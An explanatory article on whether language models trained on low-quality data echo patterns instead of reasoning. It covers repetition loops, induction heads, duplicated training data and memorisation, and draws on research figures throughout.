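# Do language models trained on low-quality data echo patterns instead of reasoning?

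## What do "low-quality data", "echoing" and "reasoning" mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is trained on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. Much of the text on the web is low-quality, including copied pages, idle chatter, mistakes, and a growing share of text produced by other language models. Critics often complain that training on such text leaves a model able to echo familiar patterns but unable to reason. Whether they are right depends heavily on which kinds of low-quality text and echoing they mean, and on what counts as reasoning.

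### How a model learns and writes

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages are more often split. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein. The model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that might come next. For example, after "So long and thanks for", the textbook's toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

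The training program runs through real text and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The measure of error is the loss:

loss = the average, over all positions, of −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

Here p is the model's probability and the bar means "given". The penalty at that position is −log 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and 2.53 if it continues with "that". A model that guesses at random among all the tokens of a realistic vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss.

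The formula doesn't measure whether the training text is true. If the text contains "7 × 8 = 54", the loss falls when the model gives more probability to 54, and Jurafsky and Martin note that nothing in this kind of training enforces correctness. A sentence that occurs a thousand times in the text is also counted a thousand times in the average, so repetition gives it more weight.

Developers train language models in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" with more weight on areas such as mathematics and code. The training distribution is the range of texts that the training data come from, together with their frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretrained model as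 an approximation of that distribution. Such a model does little besides continue text. For example, when an early GPT model was prompted to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced "The small dog crossed the road."

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, changes this. To teach a model to follow instructions, developers collect requests with suitable responses and apply the same next-token loss, but only to the responses. Later stages may reward answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and similar fields, answers that pass a program's check. Distillation is training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher with 32 billion parameters and its student with 1.5 billion.

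Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the final answer. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a training example about a man who feeds birds half a cup of seed every morning and every afternoon from December through February. The sample answer first shows that the three months have 31 + 31 + 28 = 90 days, then that two half cups make one cup a day, and finally that he needs 90 cups.

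A trained model's output also depends on decoding, the procedure that picks one token from the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats, so the model's own output becomes part of its input. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The usual alternative draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four tokens are almost equally likely.

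### Five kinds of low-quality data

"Low-quality data" covers at least five defects, and they have little to do with one another.

| Kind | The defect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | The same lines or phrases recur inside one document | A shop page with "Add to basket" under each of 200 products |
| Duplicated | The same document occurs many times in the collection | One press release on 400 news sites |
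| Trivial | The text contains next to nothing to learn | A comment thread made up of "lol" and "same" |
| Machine-generated without checking | A model wrote the text and nobody verified it | An automatic travel guide to a town its publisher has never looked up |
| Wrong | The text states falsehoods or contains faulty working | A tidy worked solution in which 7 × 8 = 54 |

Data engineers use different tools to remove repetitive text and duplicated text. Mohri and colleagues describe a standard repetition filter that splits each document into lines, paragraphs or short runs of words and throws the document out if too many of the pieces are identical. The filter kept 45.3 per cent of the tokens in their sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The press release in the table would pass this filter because no line in it occurs twice. Detecting it requires deduplication, which compares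 documents with each other.

Machine-generated text counts as low-quality here only when it is used without checking. In distillation, developers deliberately train a model on another model's output, often after discarding the bad answers.

Wrong text is the hardest to spot because it can look exactly like good text. It appears both on the web and in carefully assembled fine-tuning sets. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from a set of paired answers, where one answer in each pair is marked as better. The question is whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the answer marked as better is that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies".

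### Why quality has no single measure

Texts are hard to rank from worst to best because they can be good in one way and bad in another. An encyclopedia article can be well written and correct but appear in the collection a thousand times. A mechanic's forum post can be full of misspellings but contain the only good explanation anywhere of why a certain gearbox fails.

Developers with billions of pages to sort need a number all the same, and they commonly get it from a quality classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain how this works. Someone picks a small reference set that counts as good by decision, such as Wikipedia, books or curated question-and-answer pairs. A small program then learns to tell the reference set from ordinary web text, and a document's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the reference set. For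 an ideal classifier that score is

score = p(document | reference set) / [p(document | reference set) + p(document | web text)]

so a page four times as likely to occur in the reference set as in the web text scores 0.8. Whatever else the number tells a developer, it measures likeness to the chosen set and unlikeness to the rest. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the resulting notion of quality is a limited one, close to similarity of style or subject. It also belongs to one document at a time, which makes it blind to duplication.

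*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested the effect of style directly by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the manner of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three widely used classifiers gave the rewritten versions higher scores. These classifiers learn from a larger language model's ratings of educational value, on a scale of roughly 0 to 5, rather than from a reference set. The average score from FineWeb-Edu, the most stable of the three, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With a pass mark of 3, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the documents failed before rewriting but passed afterwards. The rewriting will have altered some of the content too, so these figures are approximate, but it's hard to see how a change of style could make that many pages more educational. The ratings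 used for training also look generous, since human raters who followed the same instructions scored 100 documents 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did.

Other researchers have replaced the single score with several. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) rates training text on eleven dimensions in four groups: language, knowledge, difficulty, and correctness and completeness. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that every quality filter reflects a view about whose language is good, and that some filters give more weight to features like document length than to factual accuracy. We therefore learn little from hearing that a model had low-quality data unless the defect is specified.

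### Three kinds of echoing

A model is echoing when it reproduces patterns from its training text, or from its own earlier output, on a problem that requires something else. This definition excludes cases where the user wants a copy, such as when a model prints a famous poem from its training text on request.

A model is in a loop when it repeats the same passage of its output over and over. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. In one of their examples, a small model had to pair the letters A to L into six two-letter words and find a probability. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then began restating how each word was formed, and ended up repeating one statement without reaching an answer.

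Recitation is reproducing stored training text, or a stored answer, instead of working the answer out. For example, a user changes one number in a well-known puzzle and the model gives the answer to the original. Researchers more often call this "memorisation", which *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) defines as the tendency to generate exact copies of training samples. (That paper uses "recitation" for only one of three types of memorisation; the broader sense used here covers all three, as well as stored answers.) Kalai and colleagues mention an extreme case, a model that only prints random documents from its training set. Its output contains no errors if the documents contain none, so accurate output is not evidence on its own that a model does more than recite.

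Template-following is subtler. The model applies the form of a familiar solution to a problem it doesn't fit. For example, suppose five shirts on a washing line dry in five hours, and the model is asked how long ten shirts take if the line has room. A model that follows the template for proportion problems would answer ten hours, but the shirts dry side by side, so the answer is still five. The wrong answer need not be copied from any training document, so a search of the training text for matching sentences might well find nothing.

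### Reasoning, and two ways to add

A workable definition of reasoning is reaching an answer through steps that each follow from what came before, using a method that also works on problems unlike the training examples. People disagree about whether this captures "genuine" reasoning, but experimenters can test for it.

The definition needs both halves. A model could produce a chain of thought by reciting the birdseed solution above from a stored copy, and each line would still follow from the one before. Giving the model a birdseed problem with different months and a different number of feedings would show that it was reciting.

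Addition is a purer example of the same thing. Suppose a training set contains all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers (90 × 90, since there are 90 numbers from 10 to 99). One learner stores every answer in a table. Another stores the carrying rule, which is to add the units, write the last digit of the total, carry 1 if the total is ten or more, and repeat for each column to the left. For 47 + 38, the first learner looks up 85. The second adds 7 + 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, adds 4 + 3 + 1 to get 8, and also arrives at 85.

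Both learners score 100 per cent on two-digit sums. Both also have a training loss of zero, because each gives the right digits a probability of 1, and −log 1 is zero. Developers therefore can't tell them apart by the numbers they watch during training.

Both learners then get the problem 347 + 238. The rule learner adds the units to get 15, carries the 1 to get 8 in the tens, and gets 5 in the hundreds, so it answers 585. The table learner has no entry for this or any of the other 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, so any answer it gives is a guess.

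Two-digit sums are in-distribution for these learners, meaning they come from the same range of problems as the training data. Three-digit sums are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from the training data in a systematic way, here by having an extra column. Both learners would get a perfect score on two-digit sums, so we can't use those sums to tell the learners apart.

Testers can catch the table learner by holding some two-digit sums back from training, because its table would have blanks where those sums belong. This is standard practice, and Jurafsky and Martin insist that test questions be new to the system. But held-back two-digit sums wouldn't catch a learner whose carrying rule stops after two columns. It would get all of them right, yet give 85 as the answer to 347 + 238. Only a problem from outside the training distribution, such as this three-digit sum, would reveal the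 flaw.

"Outside" is relative to a particular training set. Three-digit sums are unfamiliar to these learners only because their examples stopped at 99. It is easy to know what a made-up training set leaves out, but not what trillions of tokens from the web leave out. Test questions are often on public web pages, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that some may enter the training text, a problem called data contamination. A model can then score well on a supposedly new exam the way the table learner does.

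## Does repetitive training text make models repeat themselves?

Repetitive training text partly explains why models repeat themselves. Small models trained on more repetitive text produce more repetitive text, but ordinary, well-written articles also contain enough repetition to teach a model to loop. In recent reasoning models, many of the loops start at steps the model failed to learn even though its training examples were good.

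### Measuring repetition

Researchers usually measure repetition by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens:

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (L − n + 1)

L is the length of the text, so L − n + 1 is the total number of n-grams in it. For example, "the cat sat the cat sat" has six words and therefore five pairs: "the cat", "cat sat", "sat the", "the cat" and "cat sat". Three of these are distinct, so rep-2 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The text also has four three-word sequences, three of them distinct, so rep-3 is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

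Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured an average rep-2 of 3.6 per cent in human-written passages from Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. They also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on this collection, and its continuations scored 47 per cent with greedy decoding.

### Training on repetitive text

Li and colleagues used five collections of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal texts and two sets of scientific papers. They sorted each collection by rep-2, split it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Within each collection, the models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive text. Their output was also more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

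Sorting the legal texts by repetitiveness leaves room for doubt, because the most repetitive ones probably differ from the rest in other ways. So the researchers also trained models on full collections using a method they call repetition dropout. When a phrase occurs more than once in a passage, this method hides it, with a probability of 0.6, from the part of the network that uses earlier words. The model still has to predict the phrase, but can't do so by finding it elsewhere in the passage. On Wikitext-103 this cut rep-2 from 47.1 to 9.8 per cent, while hiding an equal number of random words cut it only to 38.3 per cent.

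This is good evidence that models learn to repeat themselves from repetition in their training text, but not that the text was bad. Repetition dropout made the models worse at predicting real text, increasing their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 22.0 to 28.3. Good writing repeats itself for good reasons. One Wikipedia passage in the paper explains that some generals wore rows of nine buttons in groups of three, while brigadier generals wore rows of eight in groups of two. A model can predict the second half of that sentence much more easily if it can look back at the first half.

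Li and colleagues sorted 300 such repetitions by hand. About half were grammatical, a quarter were set phrases like "pair of", and a quarter related to the text's subject. Hiding the earlier occurrence made the model noticeably worse at predicting the repetition only in the last group. So copying mostly helps the model predict words related to the text's subject.

Larger models repeated themselves less, but size alone didn't solve the problem. In Meta's OPT family, rep-2 fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the model with 66 billion still scored high. Fine-tuning made more difference. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2, in its 7-billion-parameter version, on Alpaca (a set of instructions with answers), on examples made from Wikitext-103, and on both:

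| Fine-tuning text | rep-2 of that text (%) | rep-2 of the model's output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Alpaca and Wikitext | 9.7 | 41.6 |
| Wikitext | 10.3 | 54.1 |

This order is what we would expect if repetition in the data causes repetition in the output. But the two sets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the dropout experiment. Low data quality also doesn't easily explain the result, because the text that made Llama 2 loop more came from Wikipedia, which developers often use as the standard of good text when training quality classifiers.

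### How a loop feeds itself

Language models can get stuck repeating a sentence even when their training text rarely does so. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning to Break the Loop* that immediate repeats of a whole sentence make up only 0.02 per cent of Wikitext-103. Yet a model trained on this dataset, given an article about a lunar crater to continue, wrote that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated that sentence over and over.

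The usual explanation involves induction heads. Transformers, the standard type of language model, contain many attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens to help predict the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two attention heads can work together to continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

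1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. The word "sat" now carries the information that it came after "cat".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the current token, "cat", and looks for an earlier token that came after "cat". It finds "sat".
3. The induction head then raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

Once the model has written "sat", the same procedure finds "on", and so on to the end of the sentence.

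This procedure works for any tokens, including random strings that no training document contains. Looping therefore differs from recitation, since the model copies its own recent output and doesn't need to have memorized the text. Induction heads are also useful. Olsson and colleagues found that they form early in training, at the same time as models suddenly get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling the heads in small models removes much of this ability, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

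Each time a model repeats a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Xu and colleagues fed a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token. After one repetition, more than 90 per cent of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, although the probabilities rose faster and higher for ordinary sentences. Greedy decoding tends to produce very probable sentences, so its output is especially likely to be repeated. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

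Models may repeat themselves partly because of which tokens they attend to. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model attends mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens, which inside a loop are all copies of the same passage. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related explanation, in which induction heads come to dominate the output and suppress other heads' contributions, so that one token gets nearly all the probability.

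Induction heads are probably not the whole mechanism behind repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) studied neurons that become active when a model repeats itself. In Gemma-2B, these neurons were partly in the same layers as the induction heads, but in a Pythia model and a Llama model the layers didn't match well.

The training text influences whether induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) relates their formation to two properties of the text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage, and reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as last time. If 4 tokens out of 10 have occurred before, and 2 of those 4 are followed by the same token as last time, frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training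 examples that contributed most to induction heads. These examples had a stronger effect than control texts containing the same repeated phrases, so repeated phrases aren't the only factor.

### Same training text, different models

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models and found that models trained on the same text get stuck repeating a token at different rates. The training text alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model gets stuck. The test is artificial. A model starts with two random tokens and repeatedly picks the most probable next token, based only on the latest two. The measure is the share of 96 random starts that end with one token repeating forever.

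Seven models of similar size in the comparison were trained on the same public collection, The Pile. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, but Pythia with 160 million parameters got stuck in 43 per cent of runs, while GPT-Neo with 125 million got stuck in only 5 per cent. The difference held across sizes, with every Pythia model getting stuck in more than 36 per cent of runs and every GPT-Neo model in about 5 per cent or less. The two larger GPT-Neo models reached the line-break token more often than most of the Pythia models did, but they didn't stay there.

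Vera Zúñiga also compared a Pythia model with one trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile, and the share was nearly the same (46 against 43 per cent). This is a weak test because the second model was trained on much of its smaller dataset twice, and duplicated documents seem to damage induction heads only when they recur at certain rates.

Vera Zúñiga, an independent researcher, made this observational comparison and acknowledges its limits. Models that share a collection can still differ in tokenizer, training schedule and the order of the data. A two-token window is also very different from normal use, and putting nine tokens of text in front can change the result. The share of stuck runs is a different measure from rep-n, and nobody has established how the two are related. The comparison can't overturn an experiment like repetition dropout, which changed the training and measured the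 effect, but it suggests that two models can learn different habits from the same text.

Work on Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, gives firmer evidence that the trained network matters. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that these models often get stuck in loops when writing long factual lists. When asked to name the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right, then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. The researchers edited a small set of components in each of four models, ranging from two neurons in the smallest to 1,062 in the largest. On prompts and random seeds that they hadn't used to choose the edits, the number of responses with loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384.

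They did this without changing the training text. But the neurons' settings came from training, so the edits show where a loop can be interrupted but don't explain how the model acquired it. In some comparisons, the chosen edits did no better than random edits of the same size.

### Why reasoning models loop

Loops became fairly rare in chat models as the models grew and their fine-tuning data improved. They returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. Pipis and colleagues tested several open reasoning models on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter student model looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while the teacher model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4 per cent.

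A student that had learned perfectly from the teacher's output would loop no more often than the teacher, so the difference must come from errors in learning. The student also looped more on the hardest problems (51 per cent) than on the easiest (13 per cent). Most other models showed the same pattern. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, which often found the answer to an easy problem and then got stuck repeating that they would now present it.

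The researchers also took the student's failed attempt at the letter-pairing problem, cut it off just before the final loop, and had both models continue from there. All five of the student's continuations looped again, and none of the teacher's did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

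Pipis and colleagues explain this with a simple piece of mathematics. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step with a probability of 0.7, and with probability p = 0.3 goes back and restates something. Restating is always the same easy move. The correct step depends on the problem, and there are n = 5 candidates, each of them correct equally often. A student that can't tell which candidate fits the problem at hand can only learn how often each one occurs overall. The probabilities that minimise its loss are then:

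- restating: p = 0.3
- each of the five candidate steps: (1 − p)/n = 0.7/5 = 0.14

Greedy decoding picks restating because its probability, 0.3, is higher than the 0.14 for each candidate step. Restating leaves the student where it was, so it restates again. A perfect student would give the correct step 0.7 and move on. If there were only two candidates, the imperfect student would give each 0.35 and at least try one of them. With three or more, each gets less than 0.3, so the student restates.

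The training text in this example is fine. The teacher usually makes progress, and going back occasionally is sensible. The loop appears because the student learned the easy part of the teacher's behaviour but not the hard part.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on walks through a branching network. Five paths lead away from a junction, and only one of them reaches the goal. At each point, the walker in the training examples moves towards the goal with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise returns to the start. The model found the choice at the junction hard to learn. With greedy decoding it mostly shuttled between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of cases, even though choosing a path at random would succeed in 20 per cent. When the paths were shorter, the choice was easier to learn and the loops disappeared. (The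 researchers later corrected a software error in these experiments and retrained the models, and their main conclusions held.)

### What randomness can and can't fix

Raising the temperature is the standard remedy for loops, and it makes them rarer. In the example with five candidates, a student sampling at a temperature of 1 tries one of the candidates 70 per cent of the time, so it soon gets out of the loop. But it picks the correct step only 14 per cent of the time. If every wrong choice leads back to the same point, it needs about seven attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for a perfect student.

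In the walking experiments, a higher temperature also hid the fault, but it made the answers much longer. Pipis and colleagues trained another model on walks that sometimes explored a wrong path, so that it could learn to try alternatives. At a temperature of 1, its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal within the step limit in 72 per cent of cases.

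Randomness is sometimes enough to overcome the repetition. In another version of the task, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and started again after a wrong one, so there was no hard choice to learn. The model gave the paths slightly unequal probabilities and tended to favour the same ones each time it returned to the junction. Under greedy decoding, this bias sent it down the same path almost 12 times on average, and it reached the goal in 44 per cent of cases. At every higher temperature tested, it succeeded about 99 per cent of the time.

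Once a loop is well under way, however, a common setting can make escape impossible. Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.9, and discards the rest. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only one left. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, fed eleven open models the same passages up to 200 times. Under top-p sampling, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages, depending on the model, reached a state where the token that continued the loop was the only one available at every position. Without top-p, other tokens were always available, but often very unlikely. At a temperature of 0.6, one model still looped until it hit the length limit in 53 of 360 responses, compared with 59 under its default settings.

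Developers can also penalise repeated tokens, but reasoning needs repetition, because a derivation has to reuse the same expressions from line to line. Chen and Wang found that a popular penalty called DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Lazaridis and colleagues saw a strong penalty cause a Gemma model to write "writable!", a programming command that doesn't exist, after it had already used the real one, "writeln!".

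### Going in circles before repeating

Duan and colleagues tested models on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long divisions to hundreds of digits, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguished loops of digits from loops of statements. All the open models were prone to digit loops, whether or not they were trained to reason. Statement loops occurred in less than 3 per cent of responses from ordinary models, but in 4 to 45 per cent of those from open reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models of 2025, looped in about 5 per cent of responses when they used a chain of thought, nearly always on digits.

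Statement loops usually begin before any sentence repeats. The researchers grouped sentences by the model's internal state while it wrote them, and found that the model was already cycling through the same few groups while its wording still varied. It was typically stuck and kept starting over with words like "But" and "Wait". A detector based on this state predicted 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops, often more than 40 sentences before the verbatim repetition, but it also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of normal responses. This fits the explanation from Pipis and colleagues well. A model that can't find the next step falls back on an easy one, and later starts copying itself.

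The two groups also disagree about whether looping depends on a model's size or on whether it learned by distillation. Duan and colleagues see no clear connection with either. In their figures, larger models seem to loop less within some families, but size can't be the only factor. Among Qwen models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, looping fell from 62 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 50 per cent at 32 billion. Three Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters all looped at similar rates, between 27 and 31 per cent, while a newer distilled model with 8 billion looped only 15 per cent of the time. The choice of problems also matters. QwQ-32B, the teacher that rarely looped on AIME, looped on 30 per cent of LoopBench, mostly on digits.

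### Which loops come from poor data?

The case for blaming data is strongest for the loops Li and colleagues studied, in which a fairly small model continues ordinary text with greedy decoding. In that setting, more repetition in the training text led to more looping. But most of the repetition was normal good writing, and removing it would take away something the model needs.

Repetitive text, such as a web page with the same line 200 times, may make it harder for a model to stop repeating itself once it has started. In their walking task, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless back-and-forth between the start and the junction. This hardly changed how the model began its walks, but once it had started to loop, its probability of returning to the start climbed towards 1. Without the repetitive walks in training, that probability stayed roughly constant.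 It's plausible that a few repetitive pages have the same effect in pretraining, but none of these experiments tested this by removing such pages from a large model's training text.

The statement loops of reasoning models look mainly like failures to learn from good data. So do some of the failures that remained in the larger Gemma 4 models after the edits, when Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer responses. In these cases, the models used thousands of tokens repeatedly correcting a fact they apparently couldn't recall, such as the title of a television episode. Cleaner training text wouldn't help unless it also taught them the fact. Digit loops differ from both because the correct answer to a long division may itself repeat the same digits.

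Developers can also train models directly to avoid loops. *Jais 3* (2026), which reports on six Arabic-centric models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, describes a short extra training stage that all six went through. The developers collect loops the model has produced and find the token where each one began. Training then makes that token less probable and favours alternatives the model had already ranked as plausible at the same position.

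## Do duplicated documents make a model memorise instead of generalise?

Duplicated documents do push a model towards memorising, but the harm depends on how often they recur. Training on a whole collection of good text two to four times costs little. The worst case is a small part of the collection that recurs about a hundred times, which can set a model back as far as halving its size would. The copies may be accidental, like a press release on 400 news sites, or deliberate, when developers run through the same text several times. (Developers call each pass an epoch.)

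### The worst number of copies

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90 per cent of the tokens came from text that occurred only once, and the other 10 per cent were repeats of a small, randomly chosen pool. The researchers kept these shares fixed and changed the size of the pool, so the 10 billion repeated tokens could be 1 billion tokens seen 10 times, 100 million seen 100 times, or 10 million seen 1,000 times. They then measured each model's loss on new text.

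Repetition harmed a model with 800 million parameters most at roughly the middle of the range tested, when 0.1 per cent of the data was repeated 100 times. The model then performed about as well as one half its size, even though 90 per cent of its training text was free of repeats. Repeating a larger share of the data a few times, or a tiny share very many times, did little harm. At about 1,200 repeats, for example, a model with a billion parameters performed like one 20 per cent smaller.

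This hump comes from double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on new examples falls, rises, and then falls again. It was clearest in models whose training text was 90 per cent repeats. Early in training, these models learned things that help with any text, and their loss on new text fell. Midway, they began to memorise the pool, and their loss on new text rose. Once they had nearly memorised the pool, that loss fell again. With 50 per cent repeats, the loss levelled off for a long stretch instead of rising.

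All these models trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the large ones and more than the small ones needed. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with text in proportion to model size, mostly around 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, and the hump still appeared. A model with 344 million parameters did worst with a pool of 4.5 million tokens seen about 155 times, and ended up no better than a model trained on unrepeated text with two thirds of the computation. That fraction is approximate because it depends on a curve fitted to only six models. A model a tenth the size did worst at about 1,400 repetitions.

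### Why the middle range is the worst

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the pool uses up much of the model's capacity. They give some rough arithmetic to show why training might favour this. A model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2.0, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. Perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. Suppose the larger model sacrifices half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth of its training text. Its average training loss is then

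0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly better than 2.0. The trade isn't always available, though. A billion tokens may be too many to memorise, especially if the model sees each of them only 10 times. Ten million tokens fit easily and take up little room. In between, the model can memorise the pool, but only at a high price.

This is a conjecture, and a later estimate of how much models can store suggests it is incomplete. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 2.9 billion bits for 800 million parameters. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to 2.9 bits per token, so memorising 100 million tokens should take about 290 million bits, a tenth of the total. The same calculation for the 344-million-parameter model gives less than 2 per cent. Unless ordinary training stores text very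 inefficiently, memorising the pool should take up far less than half the model.

Chudnovsky and colleagues offer another explanation, which doesn't require a neural network. They consider a simple statistical learner that predicts a number from several features, when some of the features that matter are hidden. In any finite set of examples, the hidden features partly line up with the visible ones by chance, and the learner fits these coincidences as if they were real patterns. When the examples differ, the coincidences partly cancel out. Copies of one example all carry the same coincidence, so r copies contribute r² units of error where r independent examples would contribute r. In simulations, the harm again peaked at a middling number of copies and then partly receded, as the learner fitted the repeated examples without disturbing the rest as much. Language models may suffer from both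 problems, but neither experiment shows how much each contributes.

### Worse at copying, better at reciting

Memorising repeated training data harmed models' ability to copy earlier text in a prompt more than their ability to predict ordinary new text. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row and measuring the loss. A normal model predicts each copy better than the last because it can look back at the earlier ones. When only 3 per cent of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful repeat count, models did as badly on this test as normal models up to three times smaller. On ordinary new text, they did as badly as normal models at most 1.15 times smaller.

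Some failures were more severe. In a paragraph that repeatedly mentions the Potters, a tiny model trained without repeats gave the ending "ters" a probability of over 97 per cent after "Pot" the last three times the name appeared. The same kind of model trained with 10 per cent repeats gave it less than 4 per cent. Another small model, trained with 50 per cent repeats, got no better at predicting the paragraph however many copies it had already been given.

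Duplicates make a model worse at copying but more likely to recite its training text because the two rely on different methods. Copying uses the text in the model's context and works for any text, while reciting uses only what the model has stored. Once a model has memorised a document, looking back at earlier text does not improve its predictions on that document, so training on duplicates does little to develop the more general method.

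The models' internals fit this account. Induction heads, the components that look back for an earlier match, were weaker in the models trained on repeats. In one two-layer model, a simpler mechanism seemed to have replaced the induction head. This is a fairly concrete case of memorising at the expense of generalising, but it is far from showing that duplicates ruin reasoning, because the researchers measured loss and copying and didn't test the models on reasoning problems.

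### How to tell recitation from a good guess

In the standard test for recitation, described in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), the tester splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part, and checks whether greedy decoding produces the second part exactly.

A yes-or-no test like this misses passages that a model would produce only sometimes. Testers can instead multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the second part to get the chance q of producing it in one attempt. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the number of attempts n needed for at least one success with probability p:

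n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For example, if the model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, then q, the probability of sampling the whole passage in one attempt, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Random sampling would need 135 attempts to have an even chance of producing the passage, but greedy decoding would produce it on the first.

But a model can also produce a passage it has never seen, if the passage is predictable enough. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training passages with similar passages from outside the training data. They tested OLMo 2, an open model whose training text is public, on Wikipedia. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5 per cent of the training passages and about 1.8 per cent of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recitation was good guessing.

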